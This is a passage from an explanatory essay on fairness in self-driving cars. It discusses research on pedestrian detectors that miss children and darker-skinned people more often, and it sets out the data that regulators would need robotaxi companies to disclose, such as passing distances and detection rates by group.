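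Training data may also affect who bears the remaining risk. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested standard detection models on images from American roads. The models were about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. The images contained roughly three and a half times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians. The researchers found that time of day and partly hidden bodies didn't explain the gap in accuracy.

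The algorithm can make the imbalance worse, because training usually rewards accuracy averaged over all pedestrians. If children are 2% of the pedestrians in the data, detecting ten more in every hundred children raises overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which an engineer watching the overall figure would hardly notice. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

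Those measurements come from research models working on camera images, so they don't show how large the gap is in a robotaxi, which may combine cameras with lidar and radar and track a person over many frames. But in the example of the child 12 m ahead, an extra delay of only 0.2 seconds would raise the impact speed from 24 to 34 km/h.

Germany's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics wouldn't obviously prevent this, because the planner doesn't weigh people that way. To find the gap, engineers have to label age and skin colour in their test data, even though the planner must ignore both.

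### What companies would have to disclose

Existing reports mostly concern crashes. According to Goodall, California in 2016 required companies testing automated vehicles to hand over the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. These data can help explain a crash, but they leave out the many passes in which nobody was hurt.

Injury counts are also a slow way to discover how a fleet distributes risk. With the invented numbers, an investigator would need roughly eight million passes under each setting for a good chance of showing that close passes injure more cyclists than wide ones. Passing distance is much quicker to measure. If the distance typically varies by 0.3 m between passes, about 35 passes in each of two districts would usually reveal an average difference of 0.2 m.

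To judge fairness, outsiders would therefore need at least the following:

- how much room the cars leave cyclists and pedestrians, and at what speed, by type of street and by district
- how often the cars pass each kind of road user, and how many people are injured inside and outside them
- how early the software detects children and adults, and people with lighter and darker skin, on a test that is the same for every company
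- which of these figures changed after a software update

None of this requires a company to publish its cost function. A city could measure passing distances with a roadside camera, but detection results have to come from the company, because only it can run its software on a test set. A regulator would have to keep the test images private so that companies couldn't train on them.

Cars might pass closer to cyclists in a poor district because its streets are narrower, so a fair comparison would use streets with the same width and similar traffic. If a difference remained, the company would have to explain it, whether or not anyone had intended it.
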